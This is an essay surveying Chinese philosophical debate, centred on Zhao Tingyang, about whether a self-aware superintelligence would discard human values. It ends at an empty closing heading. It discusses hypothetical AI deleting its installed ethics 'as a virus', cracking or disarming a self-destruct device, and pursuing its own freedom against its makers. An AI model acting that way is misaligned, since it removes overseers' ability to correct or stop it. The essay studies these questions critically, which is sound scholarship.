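# Chinese philosophical arguments about how a superintelligence would value humanity

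## The question, the philosophers who raise it and the words they use

Since about 2017, a group of philosophers in China has been asking how a machine far more intelligent than humans, and able to choose what it cares about, would regard people and the things they value. The most prominent of them, Zhao Tingyang (Zhao is the surname), expects that such a machine would see no reason to keep the values its makers gave it. Others draw on Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought, or on ideas of contract and mutual benefit, and think that humans and such a machine could live together.

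Western writers on AI safety worry about a related problem. They argue that human values are hard to instil exactly, so a very capable machine would probably never have held them. The two worries are easy to confuse because both end with a machine that places no value on people.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual ability. It would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that could roughly match humans across those abilities. The definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious or has desires of its own, but popular usage often assumes these traits without comment. For example, *Superintelligence development*, a commentary in the Macau Post Daily, describes superintelligence both as surpassing human intelligence in all aspects and as a "life-like entity" with autonomous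 consciousness, as though the first implied the second.

Zhao deliberately makes the same addition. He writes of a "super-AI", which Zhou, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, explains as an AI that outperforms AGI and is also self-conscious. Zhao contrasts it with the Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer that follows fixed rules one step at a time. He thinks all present AI stays within that model. A super-AI would be a "super Turing machine" with free will and subjectivity, meaning that it would act as a subject in its own right. It could then rewrite its own programs, and society's norms too, to suit its needs or its greatest benefit. For Zhao, the danger therefore begins with self-awareness, and a machine that outperformed every human at every task but had no self would still be a tool.

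Zhao has been criticised in China over whether such an AI could come about. In *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The Mind of Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits"), Qin Zizhong objects that Zhao only described what self-awareness is in humans, and did not show how a machine would acquire it or offer a test for it. Qin also distinguishes two public anxieties. Some people think AI will never become self-aware but worry that ever stronger AI is making the world severely unequal, and they can point to daily experience and empirical research. Others worry that AI may become self-aware and go on to dominate humanity or end it, which Qin connects mainly with science fiction and normative scholarship. Zhao's super-AI belongs to the second anxiety. Qin's objection weakens forecasts that a super-AI is coming, but it matters much less to the question of what one would think of us if it came.

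Value alignment is the effort to make an AI's aims and conduct agree with human values or intentions. Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu (2025), in *人工智能价值对齐的目标* ("The Goal of AI Value Alignment"), define it as ensuring that an AI agent pursues values consistent with those that people pursue. They say developers must build this in from the start because they cannot add it later. The definition does not specify whose values count. Gan and Peng reject the values of the individual user and of any particular community in favour of values on which all of humanity agrees. This presumes that such values exist and that they are good enough to pass on to AI.

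The philosophers dispute the second presumption, often criticising it as anthropocentrism, the view that humans stand above or apart from other beings and are the measure of value. Sun and Wang, in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* ("Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment"), list an anthropocentric outlook first among the biases that trap value alignment in difficulties. The others are treating technology as a mere instrument and relying too heavily on technical control. They fear that values will start to pass from machines to people, beginning with deception about values, followed by a surrender of human sovereignty and then what they call reverse colonisation. They propose that we stop seeing humans as the only subject and treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance. Zhao also distrusts anthropocentrism but would not welcome AI as a second subject.

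### Zhao's writings and the Berggruen dialogues

Zhao works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for the humanities and social sciences. He made his name in political philosophy by developing the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", into a modern plan for a political system that includes everyone in the world. He returns to this idea in nearly everything he has written on AI.

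Zhao's 2018 essay on the near and distant worries of AI brought him readers abroad. Jeffrey Ding devoted an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, *The Bostrom of China?*, to it and linked to a full English translation. Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. A professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. The title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher English readers most associated with superintelligence.

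Ding lists Zhao's near worries as a paradox about self-driving cars (which Zhao keeps separate from the well-known trolley problem), unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. The distant worry is superintelligence, which Zhao regards as an existential risk, a threat to the survival of humanity. He asked for minimum safety conditions, none of which involves teaching the machine to be good. Energy would have to be practically boundless, so that humans and machines need not compete for it. Engineers would have to build in a kind of bomb that destroys the system if it tries to alter its own programming. Because no single country could enforce such limits, the world would need a new politics, for which he proposed *tianxia*.

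By then Zhao was also taking part in a larger conversation. In late 2017 the Berggruen Institute, which promotes exchange between Eastern and Western thinkers, began bringing Chinese AI scientists and philosophers together in dialogues and workshops. According to *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the institute's announcement of the book that followed, the organisers asked what is essential to humans, nature and machines and how new technology is changing it; what ethical framework, if any, should govern relations between humans and machines; which human values, if any, AI should learn; and where Chinese philosophy should go next.

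Citic Press published the Chinese volume, with seventeen contributors, in early 2020. It opens with Zhao's chapter, on unlimited technical progress as a dangerous gamble, and closes with one by the AI researcher Zeng Yi on building a harmonious society of humans and AI. The smaller English edition, edited by Song Bing, who directs the institute's China Center, came out in September 2021. Besides Song's introduction, it has nine essays, eight by contributors to the Chinese volume and one by the American sinologist Roger Ames that is not in the Chinese table of contents. Nine of the original authors, including Zeng, are missing from it, so someone who reads only the English edition gets Zhao's warning but not the Chinese volume's most direct proposal for living with such machines.

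In the English edition, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, Song (2021) argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humanity in a supreme position in the universe, and that this helps explain why people in China have panicked far less than Westerners over the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The reasoning is that people who have always lived among other forms of existence can live with one more. This description of the three traditions has considerable support, but the claim about panic fits some contributors much better than others. Zhao writes as someone who expects catastrophe if a super-AI arrives, and the institute's announcement describes the Confucian scholars as seemingly the most alarmed, since care robots and machines that simulate affection threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests.

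In 2022 the Commercial Press in Beijing published Zhao's own short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, in ten chapters. Zhou explains that the "myth" is the appearance of a super-AI that unsettles the human claim to be the subject of history, and the "elegy" is for the humans it happens to. Zhao begins with a problem he calls "de-existence", in which the existence of one kind of being could put an end to another. The second chapter returns to the self-destruct device and to *tianxia*. The third presents a newer idea, that if an AI able to reflect on itself invented a universal language as expressive as human natural language, it could use it to reinterpret and redefine every program system, including whatever its designers had written to restrain it.

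Zhao addressed value alignment by name at the Fangtang Forum, held at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 23 June 2025 on the theme of the "ethical singularity" of the AI age. Li Qiang (2025) reports in *China Youth Daily* that the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi spoke first and called alignment an urgent task. Yao saw two approaches. Researchers could use game theory to bring an AI's behaviour into line with human wishes, with human interests first, or they could build only systems whose safety they can prove mathematically at every step. Zhao then asked whether AI needs to align with humans at all. He said that humans have done all the bad things on Earth and that no other creature has done harm beyond its biological needs.

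Zhao argued that an AI that copied human values could well become dangerous by doing so, and that a code of ethics that so often fails to bind humans would hardly bind a machine. He accepted that aligning an AI's intelligence with ours was less risky than aligning its values, but his main concern was whether people kept the ability to control it. Li's article is a first-person feature, so it includes the remarks that struck the reporter but little of the reasoning that connects them. Still, the position agrees with what Zhao had written since 2018. He trusts limits and switches, and has never put much trust in moral education for machines.

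### No single Chinese view

Zhao does not speak for all Chinese philosophers, or even for all those who write about AI. Two months before the Tsinghua forum, at a Fudan University session in Shanghai on "ultraintelligent machines", Liu Yongmou of Renmin University called research on superintelligence a "dangerous fantasy". Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025) reports that he dismissed AGI as a marketing ploy by technology firms, and compared relying on its computing power to solve present problems with "extinguishing fire with gunpowder". He wanted limited growth, with AI that people can control and that serves them. Some contributors to the Berggruen volume are sceptical on other grounds. Liu Fenghe, who writes from Buddhist teaching, denies that a machine could ever have a consciousness of its own, while Zhang Xianglong, a philosopher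 who works on phenomenology and Confucianism, sees at least the beginnings of one in deep learning. Han Shuifa, a Peking University philosopher, is more hopeful. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", 2019), he grants that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity, but he is optimistic because people also raise their own intellectual powers by inventing and improving AI. He thinks they must now take a conscious part in their own evolution.

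Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who moderated the Shanghai session, answered Liu Yongmou's charge. He told the participants that they should treat superintelligence as a "tangible reality". Later, in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), Yang (2026) conceded that scholars who see the subject as a new sales pitch have noticed a real potential for harm in the stories that industry spreads through the media, but he thought that dwelling on this would lead the discussion astray. Both men have a point. A company may well promote superintelligence to attract investors, but we could not infer from that how a superintelligence would judge human beings if someone built one.

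### Two routes to disregard

Among those who do expect the worst, there are two quite different stories about how it would happen.

In rejection on reflection, a superintelligence examines human values, understands them and discards them. Zhao's super-AI, which has its own will and interests, does this when it examines the code of ethics that humans installed and finds nothing worth keeping.

Indifference is the route by which a superintelligence never acquires human values and harms people as a side effect of pursuing other goals. It requires only great ability and a goal that takes no account of people, not self-awareness or an opinion about humanity.

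Anyone who agrees with Liu Fenghe that machines cannot be conscious has a reply to Zhao, but still needs one to the writers who fear indifference. In particular cases it can be hard to tell indifference from a verdict on humanity. At the Tsinghua forum Zeng Yi, who spoke after Zhao, imagined a human telling a superintelligence that it must protect its creator. He said it might answer that it sees humans as humans see ants, and that since humans never protect ants, it has no reason to protect humans. People usually use the ant to illustrate indifference, since someone who treads on an anthill has not judged the ants' way of life. Zeng's machine, however, gives as its reason the way humans have treated weaker creatures, which is already the beginning of a verdict on them.

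## Why a superintelligence that chooses its own values might discard ours

Zeng's imagined machine had a grievance against humans for treating ants badly, but Zhao's super-AI would discard human ethics however well humans behaved, because those ethics would be useless to it and get in its way. Zhao's argument, in his chapter for the Berggruen volume, starts from his view that danger comes from self-awareness rather than ability.

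### Why Zhao puts the danger in self-awareness

Zhao points out that every machine outdoes people at the task they built it for. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, can beat any human player, but he calls it an interesting robot that threatens nobody. He also sees no threat in self-driving cars, AI doctors or even a future robot that could do many jobs, which he would count as a new source of labour. He believes humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful it is.

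Self-awareness adds the ability to reflect on one's own actions, values and thoughts, so a self-aware being can ask whether to keep any given rule. Zhao counts self-reflection as one of the two most important marks of a human being, along with *ren* (仁), humaneness, which he explains as seeing other humans as human. He ties self-reflection to natural language, because people can use a language to explain all of that same language, as they do in dictionaries and grammars.

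Zhao thinks present AI works in a closed space of preset rules. In his example, an AI asked for the ten-thousandth digit of pi computes the answer, but one asked for the last digit computes forever, because it lacks the human ability to set a hopeless question aside. Ordinary chatbots now reply at once that pi has no last digit. Zhao did allow that people might supply the right answers to such questions beforehand, and this one certainly appears in chatbots' training data, but the example no longer shows a difference between human and artificial minds.

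Zhao also draws on the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic, with axioms that a machine could list, leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. Gödel's proof constructs a statement that in effect refers to its own unprovability. In Zhao's view, no mathematical system would produce such a statement by itself. He argues that Gödel had to force the system to reflect, and that a Turing machine would not reflect by itself either, so extra computing power would never make it self-aware. But Gödel's construction is mechanical, and a computer that has a system's axioms can write out the self-referring statement for that system. Zhao's argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that a machine will not begin to reflect on itself unless something sets it to do so. He comes close to this claim when he writes that a Turing machine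 would be hard-pressed to become a super Turing machine unless scientists implanted the change.

He calls the change an "existential upgrade", in which one type of being becomes a more advanced type. A technological upgrade only improves a being's functions. Many viruses, fish and reptiles, for example, have evolved to near perfection at what they do without becoming a higher type of being. Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who defended the reality of superintelligence at the Shanghai session, uses the same phrase in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI and an Ontological Inquiry", 2025). He rejects the view that narrow AI grows smoothly into AGI and then into superintelligence, and compares the process to a rock that has cracked without quite splitting. At one crack a tool becomes an agent, at another a superintelligent agent becomes a subject of knowledge, and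 the deepest crack concerns existence itself.

Unlike Yang's scheme, Zhao's has only tools and subjects. It leaves out agents that could pursue a goal through steps nobody prescribed and still have no self. Zhao assumes, without arguing for it, that humans could always control such an agent, and the Western writers who fear an indifferent AI deny this. The omission does not affect his case for deletion, which concerns only what a self-aware AI would do once it existed.

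### The deletion argument

Zhao begins with a thought experiment that he thinks may go back to the novelist Isaac Asimov. In it, an AI learns human emotions and values, or engineers install a code of ethics that makes it respect humans, love them and delight in helping them. Zhao objects that humans hold conflicting values, so whichever set the AI learned, it would oppose or even despise people who held another. He also argues that emotions and values would make an AI more dangerous, and he opposes human-like AI in general for this reason.

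Zhao's remaining objection applies only to a super-AI. It would have free will and would rank its own needs and interests above everyone else's. Any ethical code installed in it would benefit humans but not the AI, and would at least limit the AI's freedom and might harm it. If the AI wanted as much freedom as possible, it would most likely see the code as a virus and delete it. Zhao concludes that installing ethics in AI is not worth considering.

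That conclusion is broader than Zhao's reasons support. By his own account, an AI without self-awareness cannot change its preset rules, so it could not delete a code of ethics that engineers had given it. He may still object to such a code because people disagree about values, or because values make a machine partisan. But the deletion argument doesn't apply to most of what developers now mean by value alignment, unless their systems become super-AIs.

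A computer virus gets into a system from outside and makes it work against its owner, so an AI could see its code of ethics as a virus only if it already had a self with interests separate from that code. A man who discovers that a hypnotist has made him obey certain commands has every reason to want them gone. But a woman whose parents brought her up to be honest may examine her honesty, see that it came from them, and still want to be honest, because that wish is among the things she judges with. Western writers make a similar point when they discuss goal preservation, an agent's tendency to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Zhao's comparison with a virus fits an AI whose makers finish the mind and then add the ethics. It fits much less well if the values develop along with the mind, since there would be no earlier self for them to intrude on.

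If Zhao is right about deletion, it makes sense to look for a restraint that works whether or not the AI agrees with it, and his self-destruct device is meant to be one. He calls it the "Gödelian Program Detonator", and an attempt to alter it would also set it off. He suggests that a self-referring structure could keep even a reflective AI from disarming it, because Gödel proved that every system has loopholes it cannot resolve. But Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, and a program might be unable to prove something about a file yet still be able to erase it.

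Zhao himself has little confidence in the device, which he calls a philosophical fancy. He says it might fail because a reflective AI might have an unforeseen ability to crack human programming. The AI might also develop something like a mental disorder and set out to destroy itself while people relied on it for their survival, which would be a disaster for them too. He concludes that the only sure method is to prohibit the development of an all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

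### Where would its interests come from?

Zhao moves from self-awareness and free will to "its own needs and interests" in a single sentence, without explaining the step. Humans have needs because they have bodies that get hungry and die. A machine could inspect its own states and describe them accurately without wanting anything. Jiang (2019), published in the same journal and year as Zhao, argued that debates about AI and self-consciousness first need to clearly distinguish consciousness from intelligence. Zhao firmly makes that distinction, but he does not distinguish being aware of oneself from wanting something for oneself.

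Yet he evidently knows that one can exist without the other. Later in the chapter he writes that if a super-AI emerges, we can only hope that it has no emotions or values, since a mind with no preferences is unlikely to have evil ideas. He compares such a mind to the Buddha nature, and to the state described by the remark "I have lost myself" in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. He reads the lost "myself" as a person's preferences and prejudices, and the "I" that remains as pure mind.

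This pure mind would have no reason to delete the code of ethics, because it would only remove a rule for limiting its freedom if it preferred to be free. The deletion argument therefore doesn't apply to the super-AI that Zhao hopes for. It applies to an AI that already has at least one strong preference before it begins to examine our values. Zhao must think either that any free will wants freedom by its nature, or that the AI has acquired its interests from somewhere.

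Much in the chapter suggests that Zhao means the nature of a free will, or at least the modern idea of one. In his history, European philosophers including Descartes and Kant turned the human being into an autonomous subject who no longer answers to God. This "self-defined human" may set aside nature, history and other people's opinions and decide what to become. Everyone would then choose the version of humanity with the greatest powers, which in Zhao's view makes gene editing and AI almost inevitable. A super-AI that deleted its makers' code would be treating its makers the way this modern human treats God and nature.

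On this reading, the deletion argument is a projection from one human tradition, which Zhao thinks has gone badly wrong, and does not show what every intelligent mind must do. Zhao proposes a rival conception of reason, relational rationality, in which people try to minimise the harm they do one another before they try to maximise their own interests. He thinks it superior because individual maximisers end up in prisoner's dilemmas, where each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. He recommends it as a principle for a world political system, but the super-AI he imagines reasons in the individual way he deplores.

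He could answer that relational rationality benefits parties who can hurt one another, and that a super-AI would have little to fear from people. I think that is his best answer, but it changes the argument. The AI would then discard our ethics as much because of its power over us as because of its self-awareness, and a self-aware AI that still depended on people would have reason to keep at least some of our rules.

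An AI's interests might also arise from reflection itself. Qin, who criticised Zhao for not showing how a machine would become self-aware, describes a stage of thinking that involves doubting even one's own doubt. A thinker at this stage can change how it pursues a task, and can also strengthen, revise or negate the goal. An AI that reached this stage might arrive at aims that nobody gave it, but reflecting on an installed code might also make it more attached to that code.

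Qin also draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that the human self is rooted in a background of meaning formed by language and culture. In his view, this background makes some ways of living count as incomparably higher than others that we would more readily follow, and having an identity means finding or choosing one's place among them. If something like this is true of machines, an AI would need a background of values before it could reject any, and an AI that learned to think in human languages would have acquired much of that background from us.

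The universal language that Zhao thinks an AI might invent would not give it the missing motive either. Zhao (2019) wrote in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that an AI with such a language "could do anything it would". But a language as expressive as ours does not come with preferences, and the AI would still have to want something to have a use for it.

The motive that Zhao leaves out could come most simply from the AI's tasks. Almost any task goes better with fewer restrictions, so an AI might remove a restriction for the sake of the task, without valuing freedom in itself. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. But an AI with this motive would not need self-awareness, or the examination of human values that sets Zhao's account apart.

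### Whether parochial values are worthless

Zhao writes in the chapter that the human code would bring a super-AI no benefit and that humans disagree about values. He does not claim that human values are parochial, meaning that they suit one species with its own body, needs and history and have no authority for another kind of mind. Both of his points could be true even if some human values were binding on every rational being. The safety conditions that Ding picked out of the 2018 essay concern energy, programming and politics, not the authority of human values. Zhou's review of the 2022 book comes closest to the parochial claim, since the super-AI in the book could rewrite society's norms as well as its own programs. An AI that did this would be treating norms as arrangements it could alter. One could plausibly infer that those norms were only ever valid for humans.

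The best support for it is Zhao's view of ethics. He cites Xunzi, a Confucian thinker of the third century BC, for the idea that ethics is essentially a reasonable set of rules for dividing interests among people to restrain greed. Such rules are useful when many greedy creatures want the same scarce things and none is strong enough to ignore the rest. A being outside that situation would gain nothing from following them.

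A super-AI would not need food or a mate, and perhaps it could survive the loss of any one machine by keeping copies of itself. But it would need energy, as Zhao's own safety conditions allow. So people's rules for sharing a scarce resource could apply to it too, and only rules that depend on having a human body or family would be parochial.

Even if all human values are parochial, the AI would still need a reason to think them worthless. Someone who is not Jewish has no duty to keep kosher and gains nothing by it. He may know in detail how the dietary laws arose, yet still respect them and refuse to contaminate a neighbour's kosher kitchen. His respect comes from what he cares about, which includes his neighbour. An AI that cared only about its own freedom would drop any rule that obstructed it, whether parochial or universal. An AI interested in the variety of living things might value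 our ethics because it belongs to one species and grew out of that species' history.

Zhao argues that a superintelligence would prefer its own values to ours because it would be looking after itself. This argument is stronger than one readers may be inclined to put in its place, that a superintelligence would reject our values as parochial. A superintelligence that discarded every value with a local origin would also have to discard its own, since its wish for freedom would come from one machine's construction and training. If a local origin is no objection to the AI's values, then it doesn't count against ours, and the AI would need some other reason to prefer its own, such as the self-interest Zhao describes.

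An AI that erased the code would lose one reason to spare people without gaining any reason to harm them. Zhao's argument about harm rests partly on competition for energy and partly on his view that free will and self-awareness logically include every possible evil deed. But free will and self-awareness also include every possible good deed, so his view implies a wide range of outcomes and gives very little indication of which are likely.

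### The creation story

Zhao compares the making of a super-AI with the making of humans in the creation story. God gave humans self-awareness and free will like his own, and then could not control what they thought or did. This did not threaten him, because he was omnipotent and would remain above humans however they used their freedom. People who build a self-aware AI with free will would also give up control, but to something stronger than themselves. Zhao therefore calls the project a self-negating risk. He offers the story as a metaphor and does not claim it is science.

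The metaphor helps distinguish losing control over what created beings choose from losing the power to deal with the consequences. Any maker of free beings loses that control, but God kept that power. In Genesis, God expels the first humans from the garden when they break the one rule he gave them. Humans could not expel a super-AI from anywhere. Zhao's detonator is an attempt to give human makers an artificial version of the power God had.

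Parents, however, also make free beings who become stronger than they are. In old age they can neither control nor overpower their grown children, yet most come to no harm at their children's hands. They are protected by affection, shared needs and a society that would object. So a maker can lose both control and superior strength without being ruined, provided that what the new being wants does not clash too badly with what the maker needs. Zhao could reply that a child is the same kind of being as its parents and a super-AI would not be. He would be right, but then the danger lies in the difference in kind, and we need to know what the new kind of being would want.

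Zhao also asks why people would attempt something so plainly against their own interest. Part of his answer is that modern people calculate value and benefit one individual at a time, so what is reasonable for each person does not add up to what is reasonable for humanity. The other part is historical. Medieval scholars studied all of creation in order to understand God, which led them to study humans as its most remarkable creatures. Human thought eventually became the centre of knowledge, and the thinkers produced by this religious search displaced religion. Zhao expects the pattern to repeat, with the human subject losing its place this time. The creation story thus becomes a precedent for created beings rejecting their maker's authority on reflection, since the beings God made examined his authority and many of them set it aside.

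### Existential sovereignty

Even if a super-AI proved to be a benevolent protector, Zhao would ask why anyone had created so powerful a ruler. In his view, its mere appearance would deprive humans of their "existential sovereignty" and their metaphysical value, and they could subsist but would be "spiritually bereft". People usually focus instead on whether a superintelligence would treat us well. A contributor to China Daily, for example, attributes the concern to not knowing whether it will be "super-altruistic", as people hope, or "super-malevolent", as they fear.

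He appears to use "sovereignty" to mean that nobody stands above humans and decides what becomes of them. The subjects of a kind and competent king may be safer and better fed than if they governed themselves, but he could take all of that away. Even if he never does, the decision is still his, and a people who could not remove him, or even understand his reasons, would have stopped making their own history.

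Many people would share this feeling, but it fits poorly with the rest of the chapter. Zhao uses nearly the same phrase, "ontological sovereignty", for the modern myth that he blames for AI, the belief that humans may make themselves into whatever they like. He calls that belief a deification of humanity, so he can hardly mourn its loss. He probably distinguishes two kinds of sovereignty, condemning the individual's claim to stand above nature and history but wanting humanity to keep collective control of its own future.

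This second kind agrees with Zhao's principle of *shengsheng* (生生), the continued generation of life, which he takes from the *Book of Changes* and treats as the limit on all technology. He reads the ancient character for "to make", *zuo* (作), as a picture of a foot pressing a plough into the soil, and holds that early inventions served to secure a future in which people flourished. The principle rules out technology that could destroy the species, but it does not so clearly rule out a benevolent super-AI, which might secure human survival better than humans have. Zhao's objection to such a protector therefore has to rest on the value of governing ourselves.

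The loss of "metaphysical value" is harder to establish. Early in the chapter, Zhao prefers Confucius's definition of human beings, by which they become fully human by recognising one another as human. If that is right, a stronger being could emerge without changing what makes us human, as long as people kept recognising one another as human.

Zhao does describe something that could put an end to that. If AI met every need, he writes, people would become redundant to one another and lose interest in each other, and the technological system would determine what everything meant. This is a believable account of how people might survive but be spiritually bereft. But an AI with no self-awareness could bring this about just by being very good at providing services, and Zhao maintains that no AI without self-awareness is truly dangerous, however powerful it becomes. He could reply that by "dangerous"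 he means a threat to survival, but the loss he fears under a benevolent super-AI is not a threat to survival either.

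## Why giving AI human desires and values might make it more dangerous

Zhao also argues against giving an AI human values even if it would accept them. In the Berggruen chapter, he calls "anthropomorphic AI" the most dubious area of AI research. He writes that "the more humanity AI possesses, the more dangerous it becomes". He regards robots with human faces or voices as completely safe, but he objects to giving a machine an inner life like ours, with desires, emotions, morality and values. People may hope that such a machine would live with them as a new member of humanity, a hope Zhao compares to the lovable talking animals in cartoons.

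According to the deletion argument, a super-AI would throw out the values people installed. This argument is about what would happen if an AI kept them. The same AI couldn't do both, but Zhao expects harm in either case.

### Desire, emotion and the making of enemies

Zhao thinks that the selfish drive to do wrong comes from desire and emotion, and that values then justify it by giving people grounds for treating others as enemies and for calling behaviour unlike their own criminal. In his view, incompatible desires, interests, emotions and values have caused every human conflict. Two hungry men fighting over a loaf have nothing left to fight about once one of them has eaten it, but a man who thinks his neighbours' religion insults God can go on hating them when everyone is well fed.

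Zhao expects that an AI with emotions and values would oppose people whose values it had not learned, and would also intensify human conflict and war. A rifle works equally well for either army, but an AI that believed in one army's cause would fight with its own zeal, and might keep fighting after the soldiers wanted to stop.

The legal scholar Feng Xiang made a narrower version of this charge in a public lecture that the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* printed in April 2019. A student had asked whether a driverless car may kill a pedestrian to save its passengers, given Asimov's law that a robot must not harm a human being. Feng replied that Asimov's laws assume a relation of master and slave, and he questioned whether machines would still accept it once they surpassed humans in many fields. Humans have no single common interest, he said, so the people who train machines will give them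 different values. He called self-interest the first principle of capitalist society. A machine that learned it, he argued, would fight for its own interests and become what an economist might call a "rational robot", and that would be the beginning of humanity's destruction.

The deletion argument does not explain why a super-AI would have interests of its own. Feng thinks it would learn to have them from us. He blames the first principle of one kind of society, so a machine that learned other principles might be harmless. Zhao would still be worried if the machine learned from different people, because he blames the whole human species.

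Zhao's history is one-sided. Chimpanzees patrol the edges of their territory and kill members of neighbouring groups without any creed to justify it, so a creature can have enemies without values. People have also used values to end cruelty. Many campaigners against the Atlantic slave trade had nothing to gain from abolition and thought the trade was wrong. A mind with human desires but no human values could easily be worse than a mind with both, so Zhao's case against desire is stronger than his case against values.

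It is also unclear which machines the argument covers. Zhao writes that the technology of AI is not dangerous in itself but that an AI with emotions and values "certainly is". Yet he holds that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness. Perhaps he thinks only a self-aware machine could have emotions and values. But if a machine could be partisan without being self-aware, it could be very dangerous to the people its owners hated, even if its owners controlled it perfectly.

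### Species suicide and the naturally good machine

Zhao put the argument more starkly at the Tsinghua forum in June 2025. The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) published an edited transcript on 4 July under the title 人工智能的伦理与思维之限 ("The Ethical and Thinking Limits of AI"), and nfultz (2026) quotes the main passage in English on a discussion forum. Zhao says that trying to align AI with human nature and values risks "human species suicide". He describes human nature as selfish, greedy and cruel, and thinks this is why almost all religions tell people to restrain their desires. He argues that AI originally lacks the "selfish genes" of carbon-based life, so it is closer than humans are to the old idea of a being that is good by nature.

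Zhao seems to call giving AI human desires and values suicide because human traits, copied into something stronger, would be what destroyed us. Li reports that at the forum Zhao also called the wish to make AI a new kind of subject a self-tormenting paradox. People want an AI with superpowers to do what they cannot or would rather not do, and then fear that it will become self-aware and hurt them. Zhao said that AI should be safe as long as people do not incite it to commit crimes.

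Mencius, a Confucian thinker of the fourth century BC, held that people are good by nature, an idea Chinese children long memorized from the opening lines of a primer, the *Three Character Classic*. Xunzi thought human nature was bad. Zhao in effect agrees with Xunzi about people but applies Mencius's view to machines. But Mencius meant more by goodness than a lack of greed. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and he took this feeling to be the beginning of humaneness. A machine without selfish genes would have no inborn greed, but it would have no inborn pity either, so it would not be good in Mencius's sense.

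Selfish genes do not necessarily produce selfish animals. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who popularized the phrase "selfish gene", used the idea partly to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. The genetic inheritance that Zhao blames for human cruelty also gave parents their love for their children, so an AI without it would lack both the cruelty and the love.

Western philosophers draw a different worry from evolution. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for alignment. These arguments challenge our values because of their evolutionary origins, usually on the ground that natural selection would have favoured whatever helped our ancestors have descendants, whether or not it was right. Zhao does not need to show that our values are mistaken, because even if people were right about what is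 good, an AI that imitated them would also learn how often they act against it.

Zhao's naturally good machine is hard to find among the AI systems people use now. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, then use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers, to encourage some kinds of behaviour and discourage others. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what such models actually absorb from the writing. But skipping the later training would not leave an AI untouched by human nature, because it would still have learned from a record full of human cruelty, with less to steer it away from any of it. Zhao's description fits AlphaGo Zero much better, since that program learned only by playing Go against itself. He could reply that developers should not train AI on human writing at all,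 but an AI that had never read any would understand very little about the people it was supposed to help.

### A mind without preferences

Zhao hopes a super-AI will have no emotions or values, and such a mind would also have no use for power. He argues that an AI with preferences would have prejudices and would want power to act on them.

In his comparison with the Buddha nature, he treats that nature as a mind free of attachments. In much of East Asian Buddhism, it is the capacity for awakening that all sentient beings share. His other comparison, "I have lost myself", comes from a scene in the *Zhuangzi* in which a man named Ziqi sits leaning on a low table, breathing slowly and apparently absent. Ziqi's student asks whether a body can really become like withered wood, and a mind like dead ashes. Ziqi answers that he has just lost himself.

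The student's question also applies to Zhao's super-AI, because it is hard to see how a mind like dead ashes would do anything. Acting means choosing one option over another, which normally requires a reason to favour it. In the philosophical example of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to start with either. Zhao mentions the ass to mock human greed, which he says often leaves people stuck in the same way. But a mind with no preferences would be stuck over every decision.

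A preference can be a felt wish, such as a longing to win, or only a ranking of outcomes that determines what a system does. AlphaGo Zero presumably feels nothing about winning, yet it chooses moves that make a win more likely. A machine could therefore do a great deal without felt wishes, but one that ranked nothing could only stand still or act at random. Zhao thinks a mind without preferences would be harmless because everything is the same to it, but everything is the same only to a machine that ranks nothing.

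A Daoist could answer that the *Zhuangzi* does not recommend paralysis. Elsewhere the book compares the mind of the perfect person to a mirror, which responds to whatever comes before it and stores nothing. A machine like this would respond to each request without any plans of its own. This is a more plausible picture of a preference-free AI, and it fits Zhao's remark that AI is safe if people do not incite it. But people will incite it, and a machine that only mirrored them would help someone poison a person as readily as it would help a doctor treat one.

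Zhao's third illustration is the Monkey King, the hero of the sixteenth-century novel *Journey to the West*. He is a powerful immortal who rampages through heaven while the gods struggle to stop him. In Zhao's retelling, they still consider him dangerous when he is imprisoned under a mountain, and he stops being a threat only when he attains Buddhahood. Zhao concludes that we would be reckless to create a Monkey King of our own.

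The story supports Zhao's warning, because the gods had the Buddha to overpower the Monkey King and we would have nobody. It gives less support to his hope for a mind without preferences. In the novel, a monk on his way to fetch scriptures from India frees the Monkey King and takes him as a disciple. When the Monkey King misbehaves, the monk recites a spell that tightens a band around his head. The Monkey King protects the monk for the rest of the journey, and when he becomes a Buddha at the end, the band has vanished. By then he has been through both physical restraint and a moral education, and Zhao has little faith in moral education for machines. At the same forum, Zeng Yi described a Buddha that would care about everyone, unlike Zhao's, which would have no preference about what became of them. Li reports that a Buddhist practitioner once asked Zeng whether an AI could attain Buddhahood,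 and that Zeng thought it possible, since a superintelligence might be extraordinarily altruistic as well as extraordinarily clever.

### Whether no values are safer than good values

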